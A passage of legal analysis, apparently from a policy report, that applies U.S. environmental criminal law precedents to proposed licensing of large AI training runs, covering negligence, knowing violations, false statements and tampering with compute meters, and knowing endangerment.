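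### Misdemeanors that need no fault

Congress has sometimes gone further and made even a blameless violation a crime. The Refuse Act, part of an 1899 law on rivers and harbors, forbids dumping refuse into navigable waters without permission. The U.S. Code punishes violations with a fine of up to $25,000 per day, 30 days to one year in prison, or both. It covers people who help or authorize a violation only if they do so knowingly, but it mentions no mental state for those who commit one.

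In 1974 the First Circuit wrote that it knew of no court that had required proof of a guilty mind in the act's 75 years. Oil had seeped through the ground into the water from a tank farm owned by the defendant, White Fuel. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. White Fuel Corporation* (1974), the company could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken care, but it could have done so by proving that someone else had caused the seepage. A training law written this way would make the developer in variant (a) a criminal unless it could prove that the supplier of its measuring software had caused the violation.

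The Supreme Court allowed a similar approach to executives in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He relied on subordinates to fix the problem, and a later inspection found rodents again. The jury convicted him under the federal food law, and the judge fined him $250. The Court upheld the conviction 6–3. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he took part in it or knew of it. An executive can raise the defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

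Such convictions can lead to jail. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. But the sentencing judge found that they knew or should have known of the risks from unsanitary conditions at their farms, so the case is not an example of blameless people being jailed.

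The Clean Water Act has a version of the rule in section 1319(c)(6), which defines a "person" who can commit its crimes to include "any responsible corporate officer". The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Iverson* (1998) that an officer qualifies if he has authority over the activity that causes the pollution, whether or not he uses that authority. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon has argued that this clause and the negligence tier together may make it considerably easier to prosecute managers. It is unclear from the text whether an officer can be guilty because an employee was negligent. A licensing law could settle the point by requiring proof that the officer personally failed to take reasonable care.

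### Executive Order 14294

Federal policy has since moved against crimes that require no fault. On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations", which covers regulations that carry criminal penalties. The order describes strict-liability offenses as "generally disfavored" and directs agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. It describes prosecution as most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires and choose not to comply.

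The order also gave agencies a year to publish a list of such offenses, with the penalties and mental state for each, and directed them to specify a mental state in new rules that carry criminal penalties. In the following months, agencies including the Department of Labor published the factors they would weigh before referring a case to prosecutors. These were the harm or risk, the possible gain to the violator, whether the violator had specialized knowledge or held a license, and whether the violator was aware the conduct was unlawful.

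Negligence is a form of fault, so a negligence misdemeanor is not in the class of offenses the order disfavors. The order's preference for prosecuting people who knowingly break the rules would still count against bringing many such cases. The order might not apply to training licenses at all, because it exempts enforcement of laws related to national security or defense. It also cannot repeal a crime that Congress has enacted, and a later president could revoke it.

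### Careless compute accounting

In variant (b) of the running example, the company relies on an estimate for a smaller cluster and never updates it. Suppose it originally planned to use only 40,000 of the 100,000 chips. Over 60 days, those would perform about 8.3×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The other 60,000 chips bring the total to about 2.1×10^26. Redoing the calculation would take minutes. A jury could easily find that a reasonable executive would have asked for a new figure after the cluster more than doubled, and might even find gross negligence.

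Other errors come from leaving out part of the training. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a model with 500 billion weights, all of them active for every token, and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^25 operations

This is under the threshold. Suppose that the developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 6 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from them. Writing costs about two operations per weight and token, and learning costs another six:

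8 × (5×10^11) × (6×10^12) = 2.4×10^25 operations

The total is now 1.14×10^26, so a developer that counted only the first stage would have crossed the threshold without noticing. Whether the omission is negligent depends on how clearly the law defines what counts toward the total. The omission would be hard to excuse under a definition like the one in the July draft of the FRONTIER Act, which expressly includes reinforcement learning.

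Earlier runs can also put a model's total above 10^26 operations. If one team trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and another improves it with 5×10^25, each team stays below 10^26, but the model's total is 1.2×10^26. Restarting failed runs can also complicate the count. A chip's peak speed can double when calculations use less precise numbers, so an engineer who takes the wrong speed from a specification sheet could halve the estimate.

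In *Hanousek*, prosecutors could point to a customary way of protecting pipelines. Compute accounting is newer, and a jury might have no agreed practice to compare a developer's conduct with. The regulator could set one by requiring a new compute estimate whenever the number of chips or the training plan changes substantially. It could also require a running total of the compute used for each model and its predecessors.

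If the law copied the Clean Water Act's daily amounts, the fine in variant (b) would be between $150,000 and $1.5 million for 60 days, or at most 0.5% of the run's cost. Section 3571 might allow a larger fine, but that would depend on gain or loss, and a newly trained model may have earned nothing and harmed nobody. Under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury would also have to find beyond a reasonable doubt any gain or loss that raised the maximum fine. To threaten a company with a large fine, the licensing law would need a better formula. The possible year in prison matters more for the executive.

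### Whether carelessness should be a crime

Many lawyers consider it unjust to imprison people for ordinary carelessness. Someone who forgets to repeat a calculation has not chosen to break the law or endanger anyone, and careful people make such mistakes too. Law360's *Risky Business* (2012) warned that a plant manager could become a criminal by switching the wrong valve. Bloomberg Law's *Simple Negligence and Clean Water Act Criminal Liability* (2010) urged Congress to reconsider the simple negligence standard.

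The threat of prison could also deter useful work. An engineer who approves a compute estimate gains little if the run succeeds but could go to jail if the estimate is careless. Good engineers may refuse the task or insist on so many checks that lawful projects slow down. Like a large fine, the threat of prison could also discourage people from reporting errors.

Defenders answer that negligence is blameworthy because it means falling below a standard that others can meet. Waxman and colleagues used this point to distinguish the crime from strict liability. The other main defense is deterrence. In *Balint*, the 1922 drug case, the Supreme Court said that punishing negligence could be justified "in order to stimulate proper care". A civil fine already gives the company a reason to be careful, but the executive who approves a run may care more about finishing before a competitor. The company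 can bear the cost of a fine for her, but it cannot serve her prison sentence.

The tier also gives prosecutors a lesser charge when they cannot prove knowledge. In Pruett's trial, the jury could find a knowing violation, a negligent one or neither on each count. It convicted him of knowing violations over excess pollution at one plant and missing records at several. At another plant, where an inspector had found about four feet of sludge in a chamber that should have held none, the jury found only negligence. It acquitted him on the remaining counts. Without the negligence option, the jury would have had to choose between a felony conviction and an acquittal for the sludge. The drawback is that a lesser charge can help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas in weak cases, because a defendant may accept a misdemeanor conviction to avoid the risk of a felony one.

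A misdemeanor for gross negligence would keep these benefits without making every careless mistake a crime. It would still cover an executive who ignored repeated warnings or more than doubled a cluster without a recount, and it would still let juries convict someone of less than a knowing violation. Civil penalties could handle ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a specification sheet. This seems the better design for a training license, at least until developers and regulators have settled how to count compute. Prosecutors would lose some cases that they could win under the Clean Water Act's standard, and they would have to prove how far the developer fell short of reasonable care. To encourage reporting, the law could also bar prosecution for a negligent error if the developer had stopped the run and promptly disclosed the error.

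## Felonies for knowing violations and false statements

The Clean Water Act punishes people who know what they are discharging more severely than people who are careless. Section 1319(c)(2) of Title 33 of the U.S. Code makes it a felony to "knowingly" violate the same requirements that it is a misdemeanor to violate negligently. A first offense carries up to three years in prison, a fine of $5,000 to $50,000 per day of violation, or both. The maximums double to six years and $100,000 a day for a knowing violation committed after a conviction.

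In the running example, the same daily amounts would add up to a fine of $300,000 to $3 million for the 60 days. That is at most 1% of the run's cost, so the prison term would again matter more than the fine.

Courts have disagreed about what a person must know to be guilty. Someone pumping out a tank might know that liquid is flowing into a river, that the liquid is gasoline, that they have no permit, or that the law forbids what they are doing. The act does not specify which of these they must know. The same problem would arise under any licensing law that used "knowingly" without explaining it. Senate bill S. 5616 also contains a "knowingly" offense.

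### Knowledge of the facts and knowledge of the law

The starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). Prosecutors accused the company of shipping sulfuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without the words "Corrosive Liquid", which a federal regulation required on the shipping papers. The statute allowed up to a year in prison for anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation". A district judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had not alleged a knowing violation of the regulation.

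The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal 6–3. Justice William O. Douglas read the word "regulation" as shorthand for the acts the regulation prohibited. To be guilty, the company therefore had to know it was shipping dangerous acid, but not that a rule governed the paperwork. Someone who honestly believed they were shipping distilled water would be innocent, Douglas wrote. He also suggested that the Constitution might require more knowledge if Congress regulated pencils, dental floss or paper clips. He considered acid different because regulation is so probable that anyone who knows they have it "must be presumed to be aware of the regulation".

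Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought that "knowingly violates any such regulation" plainly required knowledge of the regulation. Two appeals courts had already read it that way. In 1960 the agency that wrote the rules asked Congress to remove or replace "knowingly", and Congress kept it. Stewart expected the ruling to make little difference to trucking companies and regular shippers, because juries would readily infer that they knew the rules of their own business. He expected it to affect the person who ships one regulated article in a lifetime and assumes the carrier will handle the labels.

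A frontier AI company is much more like the regular shipper. A small startup that rents a very large cluster for a single experiment could more plausibly say it had never heard of the license.

### How appeals courts read the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act's criminal provision originally covered anyone who acted "willfully or negligently". Ventry recounts in *Murky Water* that in 1987 Congress replaced "willfully" with "knowingly", separated the two mental states and made knowing violations a felony. Congress did not explain how much a violator had to know.

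The Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to face the question, in *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993). Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani ran a sewage plant in East Honolulu, near a popular surfing beach. Their permit limited suspended solids to 976 pounds a day, averaged over 30 days. When excess sludge built up in 1988, the two men told employees to pump it into the ocean pipe, bypassing the plant's sampling equipment. The plant released about 436,000 pounds of solids this way on some 40 occasions over 14 months, mostly at night. Lifeguards complained about sewage, but the men told health officials that nothing was wrong.

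At trial, Weitzenhoff and Mariani admitted ordering the discharges but said they had read the permit as allowing such discharges for essential maintenance. The judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove the men knew their acts were unlawful. The jury convicted them on six of 31 counts, and the judge sentenced Weitzenhoff to 21 months in prison and Mariani to 33.

Judge Betty Fletcher upheld the convictions. She relied on *International Minerals* and on the change from "willfully" to "knowingly", and concluded that the managers could be guilty without knowing that they were violating the permit or the act. After the Supreme Court decided *Staples*, which concerned an unregistered automatic rifle, her panel added a response to its opinion. The panel reasoned that dumping sewage warned people that they might be breaking the law, while owning a gun did not, because about half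 of American homes contained one.

Five other Ninth Circuit judges wanted the full court to rehear the case. Writing for them, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld accepted that the two men had probably known they were violating their permit. But a jury following the same instructions would also have convicted managers who honestly and reasonably believed that the permit allowed the discharges. Everyone who manages a plant with a discharge permit knows that it discharges pollutants, so that knowledge cannot separate criminals from people doing their jobs. Kleinfeld also thought it made no sense for Congress to punish a negligent violation as a misdemeanor and a violation without even negligence as a felony.

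Kleinfeld calculated that the sludge exceeded the permitted amount by only about 6%. This probably understates the violation, because the plant's ordinary treated wastewater also contained solids that counted toward the limit. But his legal argument does not depend on the figure, and it would apply to a developer whose license capped the number of operations in a training run. The developer would know that it was training a model, as the license allowed, but might not know that it had passed the cap.

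The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States of America versus Attique Ahmad* (1996). Ahmad owned a gas station in Conroe, Texas, where water had leaked into an underground gasoline tank. In January 1994 thousands of gallons of gasoline from the tank ended up in the town's sewers. Ahmad said he had thought he was discharging only water. The trial judge gave the jury a list of elements in which "knowingly" came before "discharged" but not before "a pollutant". Jurors could therefore have convicted Ahmad of a felony even if they believed him.

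The Fifth Circuit reversed Ahmad's conviction. It required knowledge of each element of the offense, which Davis (2010), in *Water Criminals*, takes to include knowing that one has no permit. It also held that the Clean Water Act's felonies were too severe to count as public welfare offenses without a clear statement from Congress. Shanoff (1997) reports in *Polluter Pleads Ignorance And Wins* that the ruling angered the Justice Department and environmentalists. That title makes the decision sound broader than it was, because the court did not excuse people who had never heard of the act. Ahmad's defense was that he did not know what was in the pump, and Douglas had already said that a person who mistook acid for distilled water would be innocent.

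A year later, in *United States v. Wilson* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed felony convictions for filling wetlands without a permit. The court required proof that the defendants knew the facts behind each element, such as what they were discharging, the features that made the land a wetland, and that they had no permit. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew they needed one. The court required knowledge that the permit was missing only because someone might honestly mistake another document for a valid permit.

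Most appeals courts that have considered the question side with the Ninth Circuit. Davis counts the Second and Eighth Circuits among them, and notes that the Sixth expressed the same view of the act in a case about hazardous waste. He argues that these courts misuse the idea of a public welfare offense, which the Supreme Court developed for statutes that mention no mental state. Congress wrote "knowingly" into this one. He also doubts that the stricter rule would let many polluters escape, because the people prosecutors usually charge work in the industry and understand its permits.

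### *Rehaif* and *Ruan*

Two later Supreme Court decisions strengthen the case for requiring knowledge of every fact that makes the conduct criminal. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), Hamid Rehaif, a foreign student, went to a firing range after his university had dismissed him and his immigration status had ended. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns, and a separate provision punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Rehaif knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country unlawfully. They did not have to prove that he knew of the ban.

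The Clean Water Act has the same structure, with one provision setting out the prohibition and another punishing anyone who "knowingly violates" it. In *Weitzenhoff*, the Ninth Circuit had cited this part of the gun law as a comparison. *Rehaif* makes it harder to argue that "knowingly" covers only the act of discharging.

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned doctors convicted of illegally prescribing addictive drugs. The statute prohibits knowingly distributing such drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that once a doctor offers evidence of being authorized to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescriptions in question were unauthorized. Prescribing drugs is a normal part of a doctor's work and becomes wrong when it is unauthorized. Kleinfeld had reasoned similarly about sewage plants with discharge permits.

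Neither decision overruled *International Minerals* or interpreted the Clean Water Act, so *Weitzenhoff* remains a precedent. But the Ninth Circuit has narrowed its approach. In *United States v. Lucero* (2021), it reversed the convictions of a man who had charged companies to dump dirt on land near San Francisco Bay, because the trial judge had not told jurors they could convict only if he knew he was discharging into water. The court held that he did not need to know the water was legally protected.

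### The executive who had never heard of the license

The executive in variant (c) would be guilty under *International Minerals*, *Weitzenhoff*, *Ahmad* and *Wilson*. She knows the size of the run and that the company has no permission for it, but she does not know that the law requires a license. *Rehaif* would not help her, because her only mistake is about the criminal prohibition itself.

Her lawyers could argue from *Ruan* that she did not know the run was unauthorized. A court would probably reject this argument. The doctors in *Ruan* worked within a licensing system and disagreed with prosecutors about what their authorization covered. If that reasoning also protected someone who had never heard of the system, the knowing offense would be almost the same as a willful one, which requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful.

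The courts' disagreement matters more for other honest mistakes. The table shows how each approach applies to a training law that punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the licensing requirement.

| What the executive wrongly believes | Ninth Circuit, *Weitzenhoff* | Fifth Circuit, *Ahmad* | Kleinfeld's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run will stay below the threshold | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
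| The company already holds a license | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| No law requires a license | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |

The first row could change the whole penalty scale. If knowing that one is training a model were enough, the careful developer in variant (a) and the careless one in variant (b) would both have committed a three-year felony, and the misdemeanor for negligence would have almost no purpose. A drafter can avoid this by defining the felony as training a model without a license while knowing that the run exceeds, or will exceed, the threshold. The statute should also state that ignorance of the licensing requirement is no defense, which would settle variant (c).

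The Clean Water Act contains a possible compromise. Section 1319(c)(2)(B) makes it a felony to knowingly put a pollutant into a public sewer when the person "knew or reasonably should have known" that it could injure someone or damage property. A training law could similarly require knowledge that a large run was under way, but only negligence about its size. Prosecutors would find this much easier to prove, but it would make the executive in variant (b) a felon for failing to repeat a calculation. The misdemeanor seems more appropriate for her.

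Cloud companies that rent out chips need separate treatment. The Ninth Circuit distinguished Weitzenhoff's case from an earlier one in which a man delivered hazardous waste to a facility that had no permit. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew this, because he was not in the best position to check. A cloud provider may likewise know that a customer is using 100,000 chips without knowing whether the regulator has approved the run. Under the same reasoning, the provider would be guilty only if it knew that the customer had no license. Requiring providers to ask for a copy of the license before renting out a cluster that large would remove most of the doubt.

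### Whether developers should expect regulation

In the acid and sewage cases, the defendants' ignorance of the rules mattered little because anyone handling such material should expect rules. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court based its ruling on the nature of the regulated device, what people could legitimately expect when dealing with it, and the penalty. The Court called its holding narrow and offered no general test, so both sides in a case about AI training could use these factors.

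Prosecutors would point out that nobody casually trains a model with 10^26 operations. Companies that can pay for such a run employ lawyers and follow AI policy closely, and OpenAI has advocated licenses. Several states already regulate developers of the largest models, and the leading developers have warned that their models could cause serious harm. Such a company is much more like the acid shipper than like one of the millions of Americans who own a rifle.

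Developers would answer that training is a calculation, and that nothing in the data center is poisonous or explosive. The same chips and methods produce systems for translation and weather forecasting. Any danger comes later, when someone uses the model or the model acts. Acid is recognizably dangerous in any quantity, but a run slightly above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it. American companies have never needed permission to write software. Developers could also cite *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat films and magazines as products whose sellers should expect strict regulation. A language model that produces text may seem more like a film or magazine than like sewage.

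The penalty does not settle the matter. Three years in prison is well below the ten years in *Staples* but above the one year in *International Minerals*. The Ninth Circuit observed that *Staples* had stopped short of excluding felonies from the class of public welfare offenses.

The prosecutors' argument convincingly supports presuming that a frontier developer knows about a licensing law. It does not show that the developer knows the size of its training run, which turns a lawful activity into a crime, as the rifle's automatic fire did in *Staples*. Davis describes a contrasting case, in which people could be convicted of assaulting a federal officer without knowing the victim's job. Assault is wrong whoever the victim is, and the officer's job only gave the federal government jurisdiction, whereas training a model just below the threshold would be legal. Treating training as a public welfare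 matter therefore justifies convicting the executive in variant (c), but not one who had honestly miscounted.

### Proving that someone knew a number

Nobody can perceive 10^26 operations the way a plant manager can see and smell sludge, and the total depends partly on how efficiently the chips run. Suppose the developer in the running example plans to use its chips for only 30 days. If its engineers expect to achieve 35% of the chips' top speed, they will forecast about 9.1×10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. If the chips actually achieve 40%, the total will be about 1.04×10^26. The run would cross the threshold only about a day before it ended, and the executive who approved the forecast would not have known at the time that the run would need a license.

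Prosecutors would have to show when someone recognized the error and who learned of it. Engineers may have seen the higher speed on a dashboard without calculating the resulting total, or may have told a manager who never told the executive. In *Weitzenhoff*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions without needing to rely on the permit's numerical limit, because the permit separately prohibited putting removed sludge into the ocean and the managers had admitted doing that.

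Knowledge is easier to prove when the run is far above the threshold. In the running example, the 60-day run would exceed 10^26 operations if the chips achieved just 20% of their top speed. An executive who had seen the plan could hardly claim to have expected the run to stay below the threshold. A rule requiring a named officer to approve the compute estimate and keep it current would also help, because each approval would be evidence of what the officer knew on that date.

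### False statements and tampering

The Clean Water Act has a separate felony for deceiving the regulator. The EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* divides section 1319(c)(4) into two offenses. The first is knowingly making a material false statement, meaning one that could influence the agency, in a document that the act requires someone to file or keep. The second is knowingly falsifying a monitoring device or method that the act requires, tampering with it, or making it inaccurate. Each offense carries up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. For a violation after an earlier conviction, the maximums rise to four years and $20,000 a day.

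In a licensing system, the felony for false statements would cover an application that described a planned run as using 5×10^25 operations when the person signing it knew the plan was for 2×10^26. It would also cover deliberately leaving the reinforcement learning stage out of a total that was supposed to include it. If the law required the developer to keep a compute log, inventing an entry in that log would be an offense even if the developer never sent the log to anyone.

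The tampering offense would apply to an engineer who disconnected a required meter or changed its software to report half the true count. Because the offense covers monitoring methods as well as devices, it could also apply to a developer whose meter worked perfectly but who paused half of its chips whenever the regulator's software took a reading. *United States v. Sinskey* (1997) involved similar conduct. Workers at a South Dakota meatpacking plant arranged its wastewater releases so that routine samples would contain acceptable amounts of ammonia, and they reported only the favorable test results. A jury convicted Timothy Sinskey, the plant manager, of making a required monitoring method inaccurate and of knowingly exceeding the permit's limits.

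False statements may be easier to prove than unlicensed training. Prosecutors could compare the figure in the application with the one in an internal email from the same week. They would not need to prove that the run passed the threshold, which might require reconstructing months of computation from incomplete records. The crime would be complete when an executive signed the form, even if the regulator caught the lie before training began. The dispute over whether developers should expect regulation would also matter much less, since everyone knows it is wrong to lie on an official form.

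An honest mistake would not be a crime under this section. A forecast is harder to challenge than a record of past computation because a wrong prediction may have been sincere. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who signed the forecast did not believe it, for instance with evidence that the company had already bought enough electricity for a run twice as long as the one forecast.

The section would also miss a developer that never applied for a license and kept no required records. The executive in variant (c) would probably fall into this gap, since she does not know that the licensing system exists. The law could narrow the gap by requiring compute logs for runs well below the threshold, so that more developers had to keep accurate records. Another statute, section 1001 of Title 18, punishes spoken or written lies to federal agencies with up to five years in prison, but it requires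 willfulness and would not help if the developer had told the agency nothing.

Under the Clean Water Act, a person in charge of a facility who knows of a harmful spill of oil or hazardous substances and does not immediately notify the government can receive up to five years in prison, according to the EPA. That is two years more than the maximum for a first knowing discharge. A licensing law could impose a similar duty on anyone who learns that an unlicensed run has passed the threshold. If an engineer showed an executive on day 40 of a run that the compute count had been wrong, prosecutors would need to prove only that the conversation took place, that the run was over the threshold, and that the executive did not report it.

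## A higher felony for knowingly endangering people

Knowing violations range from those that do little harm to those that put lives at risk. The Clean Water Act treats those that put lives at risk as a separate felony, called knowing endangerment, with a maximum prison term five times as long as for other knowing violations.

### The offense and its proof rules

Section 1319(c)(3) of Title 33 of the U.S. Code applies to a person who knowingly violates the act's main requirements and is aware, while doing so, that he "thereby places another person in imminent danger" of dying or suffering serious bodily injury. Prosecutors must prove the ordinary felony, and also that the violation created the danger and the defendant knew it did. They don't have to prove that anyone was hurt. Serious bodily injury includes extreme pain, unconsciousness, lasting disfigurement and the long-term loss of a physical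 or mental function.

An individual can receive up to 15 years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The maximum fine for an organization is $1 million. These maximums double for a violation committed after an earlier conviction for the same offense. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2010 manual set the base offense level for knowing endangerment at 24, which meant 51 to 63 months in prison for a first offender before any adjustments.

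These fines are flat amounts, while the fine for an ordinary knowing violation can reach $50,000 per day. After 20 days, a company could face a larger fine for the less serious crime. In the running example, the 60-day run could bring a fine of up to $3 million for the knowing violation but at most $1 million for endangering people. A licensing law that copied both tiers would need to correct this.

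The statute requires proof that an individual was actually aware of the danger or actually believed it existed. Prosecutors may not attribute one person's knowledge to another, so a researcher's alarming discovery does not make an executive guilty if it never reached her. They can use circumstantial evidence, including evidence that she took active steps to avoid learning about the danger. The Model Penal Code allows awareness of a high probability to stand in for knowledge, but under this statute, avoiding information is only evidence from which a jury may infer that she already knew.

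The ban on attributing knowledge does not protect companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash transactions, the First Circuit let jurors combine what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. Prosecutors could try the same argument against an AI developer whose security team knew that its model was easy to steal and whose biologists knew what a thief could do with it.

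Consent is a defense if the danger was a reasonably foreseeable hazard of the endangered person's occupation, or of medical treatment or an experiment whose risks the person had been told about. The defendant has to prove consent, but only by a preponderance of the evidence. This defense would rarely matter in a training case, because the public does not consent to the risks of a model.

### Why the charge failed in *Borowski*

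John Borowski owned a company in Burlington, Massachusetts, that made mirrors for aerospace guidance systems. The company plated the mirrors with nickel and used nitric acid to strip off faulty plating. Employees bailed the spent chemical baths by hand into sinks that drained to the public sewer. The solutions splashed onto their skin, and workers described rashes, chest pains and daily nosebleeds. Borowski knew about the health risks and that the dumping broke federal limits, but he ordered it anyway. A jury convicted him and his company of knowing endangerment.

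Judge Hornby (1992), writing for the First Circuit in *United States v. John Borowski*, ordered acquittals, though he called the defendants' conduct "utterly reprehensible". He read the word "thereby" in the Clean Water Act to require that the violation itself cause the danger. The violation occurred only when the chemicals entered the public sewer, and the employees would have faced the same hazards if they had emptied the chemical baths into drums for lawful treatment. Hornby admitted that the word could also be read the other way, but he reasoned that the Act protects water, that other laws protect workers, and that courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

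An unlicensed developer could similarly argue that the lack of a license did not endanger anyone because its model would have been just as dangerous with one. Prosecutors could answer that the regulator would have refused the license or required safeguards, but they would have to persuade a jury of that. A licensing law could avoid this dispute by covering any danger that arises from the unlicensed training run or from the model it produces.

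### Convictions over hazardous waste

Prosecutors have had more success under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs hazardous waste from its creation to its disposal. The act's knowing endangerment felony carries the same 15-year maximum and the same fines for a first offense, according to the EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*. The act has a stricter knowledge requirement, under which the defendant must be aware or believe that the conduct is "substantially certain" to cause danger of death or serious injury.

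The first defendant convicted was Protex Industries, which cleaned and reused 55-gallon drums, many of which had held toxic chemicals. The jury found that the company had endangered three employees by giving them far too little protection. Government experts testified that solvents had given two of them a disorder that affects personality and can impair memory. All three had a permanently higher risk of cancer. Protex objected that an unspecified cancer at some unknown future time was not a serious bodily injury.

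Judge Saffels (1989) upheld the conviction for the Tenth Circuit in *United States of America v. Protex Industries, Inc.* He relied on the evidence of mental impairment, so the case does not settle whether the cancer risk would have been enough on its own. He also approved a broad jury instruction on imminent danger, which covered conditions that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death or serious injury unless corrected. He read "substantially certain" as describing the defendant's state of mind, not how likely the injury had to be. Because Protex was a company, it faced fines rather than prison.

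The Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America versus Christian A. Hansen* (2001) involved a chemical plant in Brunswick, Georgia, whose parent company was bankrupt. The plant's treatment system could not keep up with its wastewater, so water containing mercury and caustic chemicals collected on the floors where people worked, and workers suffered burns. In 1988, federal health researchers tested 58 employees and found that 29 had mercury levels in their urine above the World Health Organization's recommended limit. They sent their findings to Alfred Taylor, who later became plant manager.

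A jury convicted Taylor, the company's founder Christian Hansen, and Hansen's son Randall, who had become interim chief executive. The judge sentenced Christian Hansen to nine years in prison, Taylor to six and a half, and Randall Hansen to three years and ten months. The sentences also covered conspiracy and other environmental crimes. The defendants argued that the workers had accepted the hazards of their trade, but the court pointed out that the company's North Carolina plant did not have these conditions. The workers had also complained, and the company had suspended nine of them for refusing to go under the production floor to repair a pump.

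The longest of these sentences went to Allan Elias, who owned a fertilizer company in Idaho. Olson, Sansonetti and colleagues describe the facts in *Elias v. United States*, the government's brief opposing Supreme Court review. In August 1996 Elias ordered employees to clean a 25,000-gallon tank that he knew contained cyanide sludge. They asked for safety equipment, but he provided none. After the first attempt they reported sore throats, and he sent them back the next morning. One of the employees, Scott Dominguez, collapsed inside the tank. Elias told the fire chief and the treating doctor that there was no cyanide in it. Dominguez survived with severe and permanent neurological damage.

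The judge sentenced Elias to 17 years for knowing endangerment, two counts of illegal disposal and a false statement. It was then the longest sentence ever imposed for an environmental crime, according to ISHN's *17 year jail term for enviro crime*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the prison term but set aside a $6.3 million restitution order.

### Whether a training run creates imminent danger

In each of these convictions, the defendant endangered their own workers, who were in direct contact with the hazard. The people an AI model might harm are usually strangers, and the harm may come long after training or not at all.

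Suppose that in variant (e), engineers test a saved copy of the unfinished model on day 40 and find that it gives substantial help with making a dangerous virus. The executive reads their report and lets the run continue to day 60. The statute requires knowledge at the time of the violation, so only the last 20 days could count as knowing endangerment. If the engineers had waited to test the finished model, the executive would have learned of the danger too late to commit the higher felony, because the crime consists of training and the training would already have ended.

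The closest precedent is *United States v. Villegas*. In 1988, schoolchildren found glass vials of blood on a Staten Island beach, some containing the hepatitis B virus. Investigators traced vials found later in New Jersey to Geronimo Villegas, co-owner of a Brooklyn blood-testing laboratory, who had hidden them among rocks beside the Hudson River. A jury convicted him of knowing endangerment, but Judge Korman (1991) set those convictions aside.

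Korman accepted that "imminent" does not mean immediate, but he concluded that the danger must be a highly probable result of the violation, not just a possible one. A government expert had testified that infection was very likely if a broken vial cut someone's skin, but that the risk of such a cut was low. Prosecutors had also offered no evidence that Villegas knew where the tides would carry the vials, or that people walked on the rocks. An appeals court later threw out Villegas's remaining convictions, holding that a person who drops vials by hand is not a "point source" such as a pipe. Korman's reading of "imminent danger" is therefore the view of one trial judge.

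Korman did not object that the potential victims were strangers. The charge failed because the harm was unlikely, and this would be the main obstacle in a training case too. Suppose the executive believes there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is ten:

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Yet there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. Under Korman's test she would not be guilty, while an employer who sends one worker into a tank of cyanide would be. The test depends on how probable the harm is, not on how many people it would affect.

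Prosecutors would prefer the *Protex* instruction, which requires only that conditions could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury, but they would still struggle to show that a 1% chance meets it. The Clean Water Act's existing wording would fit a model already doing harm during training, for example by interfering with a hospital's computers. In most other versions of variant (e), a court applying that wording would probably convict the executive only of the ordinary knowing violation.

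### Redrafting the offense

One solution is to replace "imminent danger" with "substantial risk". Judges already use similar language at sentencing. In a case that reached the Tenth Circuit (2003), a probation officer recommended a longer sentence for illegally storing large quantities of ignitable waste in a city, because the storage created a substantial likelihood of death or serious injury. The waste might never have exploded, and nobody could have identified the victims in advance.

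The word "substantial" is vague, though, and a court might decide that a 1% risk is too small to qualify. The law could state that a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is greater. It should also require that the defendant knew of a danger from the particular training run. Several AI executives have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If such statements were enough to prove knowledge, every knowing violation by their companies might become knowing endangerment, and the lower felony would have little use.

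Congress has used even weaker language in civil law. The hazardous-waste act allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Oklahoma sued poultry companies under this provision over chicken litter that farmers spread as fertilizer, but failed to get a preliminary injunction, as Legal Planet's *No pre-contamination chicken litter injunction* (2009) reports. Wording this loose may be suitable for an order to stop a training run, but it seems too loose for a 15-year felony.

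A second option is to require recklessness instead of knowledge, which would cover someone who saw a real chance of disaster and went ahead anyway. Federal sentencing rules contain a comparable standard, a "conscious or reckless risk" of death or serious injury. In *United States v. Maestas*, Briscoe (2011) considered whether that standard justified a longer sentence for a man who had tried to steal contaminated gold from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

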